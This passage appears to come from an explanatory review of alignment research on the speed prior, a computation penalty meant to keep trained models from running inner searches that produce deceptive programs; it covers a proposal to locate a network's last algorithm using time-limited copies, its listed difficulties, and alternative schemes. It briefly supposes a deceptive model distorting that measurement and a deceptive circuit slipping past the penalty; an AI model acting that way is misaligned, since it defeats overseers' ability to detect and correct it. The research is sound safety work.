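*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, published that December, gives up on the fixed point. Its author wants a penalty on the last algorithm a program runs, however many searches came before it. For a program that doesn't search, this is just an ordinary speed penalty. The author proposes to measure the last algorithm by subtraction:

time of the last algorithm = time of the whole run − time before the last algorithm began

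The earlier figures for the mail program show the effect.

| Program | Steps in the whole run | Steps before the last algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the slow classifier | 1,020,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Continues to the fast classifier | 30,001,000 | 30,000,000 | 1,000 |

A penalty on the difference favours the program that continues over the one that stops early, reversing the preference under an ordinary penalty. But it leaves the search itself unpenalised, so the outer learner would favour a program that saves a single step at the end, however long it searches. A small additional penalty on the whole run would limit this. To keep the fast classifier ahead, the additional penalty per step would have to be less than about 1/1,500 of the penalty on the last algorithm's steps.

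In a neural network, the hard part is finding where the last algorithm begins. The author suggests pausing the model's training and training a copy on the same task with a slightly lower time limit. The copy should answer as well as possible, but its answer must differ from the original's, and it should run for as long as the limit allows. Ideally, the copy repeats the same search, can't finish the last algorithm, and falls back on its best earlier answer.

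The developer then trains more copies with the limit lowered by 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. When the limit falls before the start of the last algorithm, the answer should change again. For the slow classifier, this happens when the limit is lowered by between 16,384 and 32,768 steps, and further copies narrow down the point.

The author presents this as a sign that a solution may exist in principle and admits many difficulties:

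- Training the copy may change its search, so that the two running times are no longer comparable. Randomness in the model causes the same problem.
- If a search runs candidates in turn or in parallel, there may be no single last algorithm.
- An algorithm that builds up its answer gradually may give different partial answers at many points.
- The copy may fall back on an answer from much earlier in the search, as Lucassen pointed out. Its answer then doesn't change at the right point, and the penalty covers part of the search too.
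- The copy's aims include sudden, extremely large penalties, which may prevent training from producing the intended behaviour.
- The method is far too slow for practical use. By the author's estimate, a last algorithm of 20,000 steps could require about 15 copies for each task at every step of training.

A deceptive model could also distort the measurement. Some programs would have no earlier answer to fall back on. The mail program, for instance, classifies the new message only after choosing a classifier.

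Tools that could read the search from the network's internal values would make the copies unnecessary. But the author expects that tools this powerful could also prevent deception directly, which would leave little need for the speed penalty.

Even a penalty that carried over perfectly would face a theoretical limit, because finding the smallest circuit for a given function is notoriously hard. A 2020 result by Santhanam implies, if an unproven conjecture holds, that an efficient general method for finding it would make private-key cryptography impossible. It would therefore be surprising if training could quickly and reliably find the smallest circuit for every task. Training might still come close, but the remaining gap could leave room for a deceptive circuit only slightly larger than the smallest one.

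The author also tried changing the training tasks instead of the penalty, by mixing in mazes that already showed the first part of the route. These would be easy enough to solve without a search, and the model might then solve whole mazes by combining the fast routines it had learned. The author reports that this approach failed.

### Removing the inner level

Christiano's long-term remedy is for the outer learner to learn directly what an inner search would have found. In his 1,000-bit example, the outer learner would discover that a certain search method works well and use it to find M as an ordinary candidate. A speed penalty could then apply to M directly.

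To do this, the outer learner would have to represent a hypothesis such as "some program with this property runs within this time limit" and then do its own search for that program. Christiano thinks this is probably possible but doesn't give a method. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters by a fixed rule, so it has no obvious way to adopt a better search method it finds. For the mail program, removing the inner level would mean training a separate classifier for each person, using a method that the designers can inspect and penalize.

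A 2021 comment under *Open question* describes how the preference might carry over without removing the inner search. In its scenario, designers find a model using a safe search method that penalizes computation, performs well and never produces deceptive programs. But the model runs its own unsafe search and bases a long-term forecast on the program that search finds. Nobody can check the forecast for years, so people have to judge it by how the model produced it.

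The model could have used the safe method instead and found a program that fits the available data just as well. Evaluators who understand the reasons for the safe method would trust that program more wherever the two programs' forecasts differ. The model would therefore get a better rating if it also searched safely.

In this scheme, the preference carries over through the evaluators' judgement, so the scheme doesn't need a speed penalty to have a fixed point. But it requires a safe search that performs as well as the unsafe ones, and evaluators who can tell which kind of search the model used. The commenter considers it "totally unclear" whether an approach like a speed penalty could work at every level in this way, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter researchers from trying.
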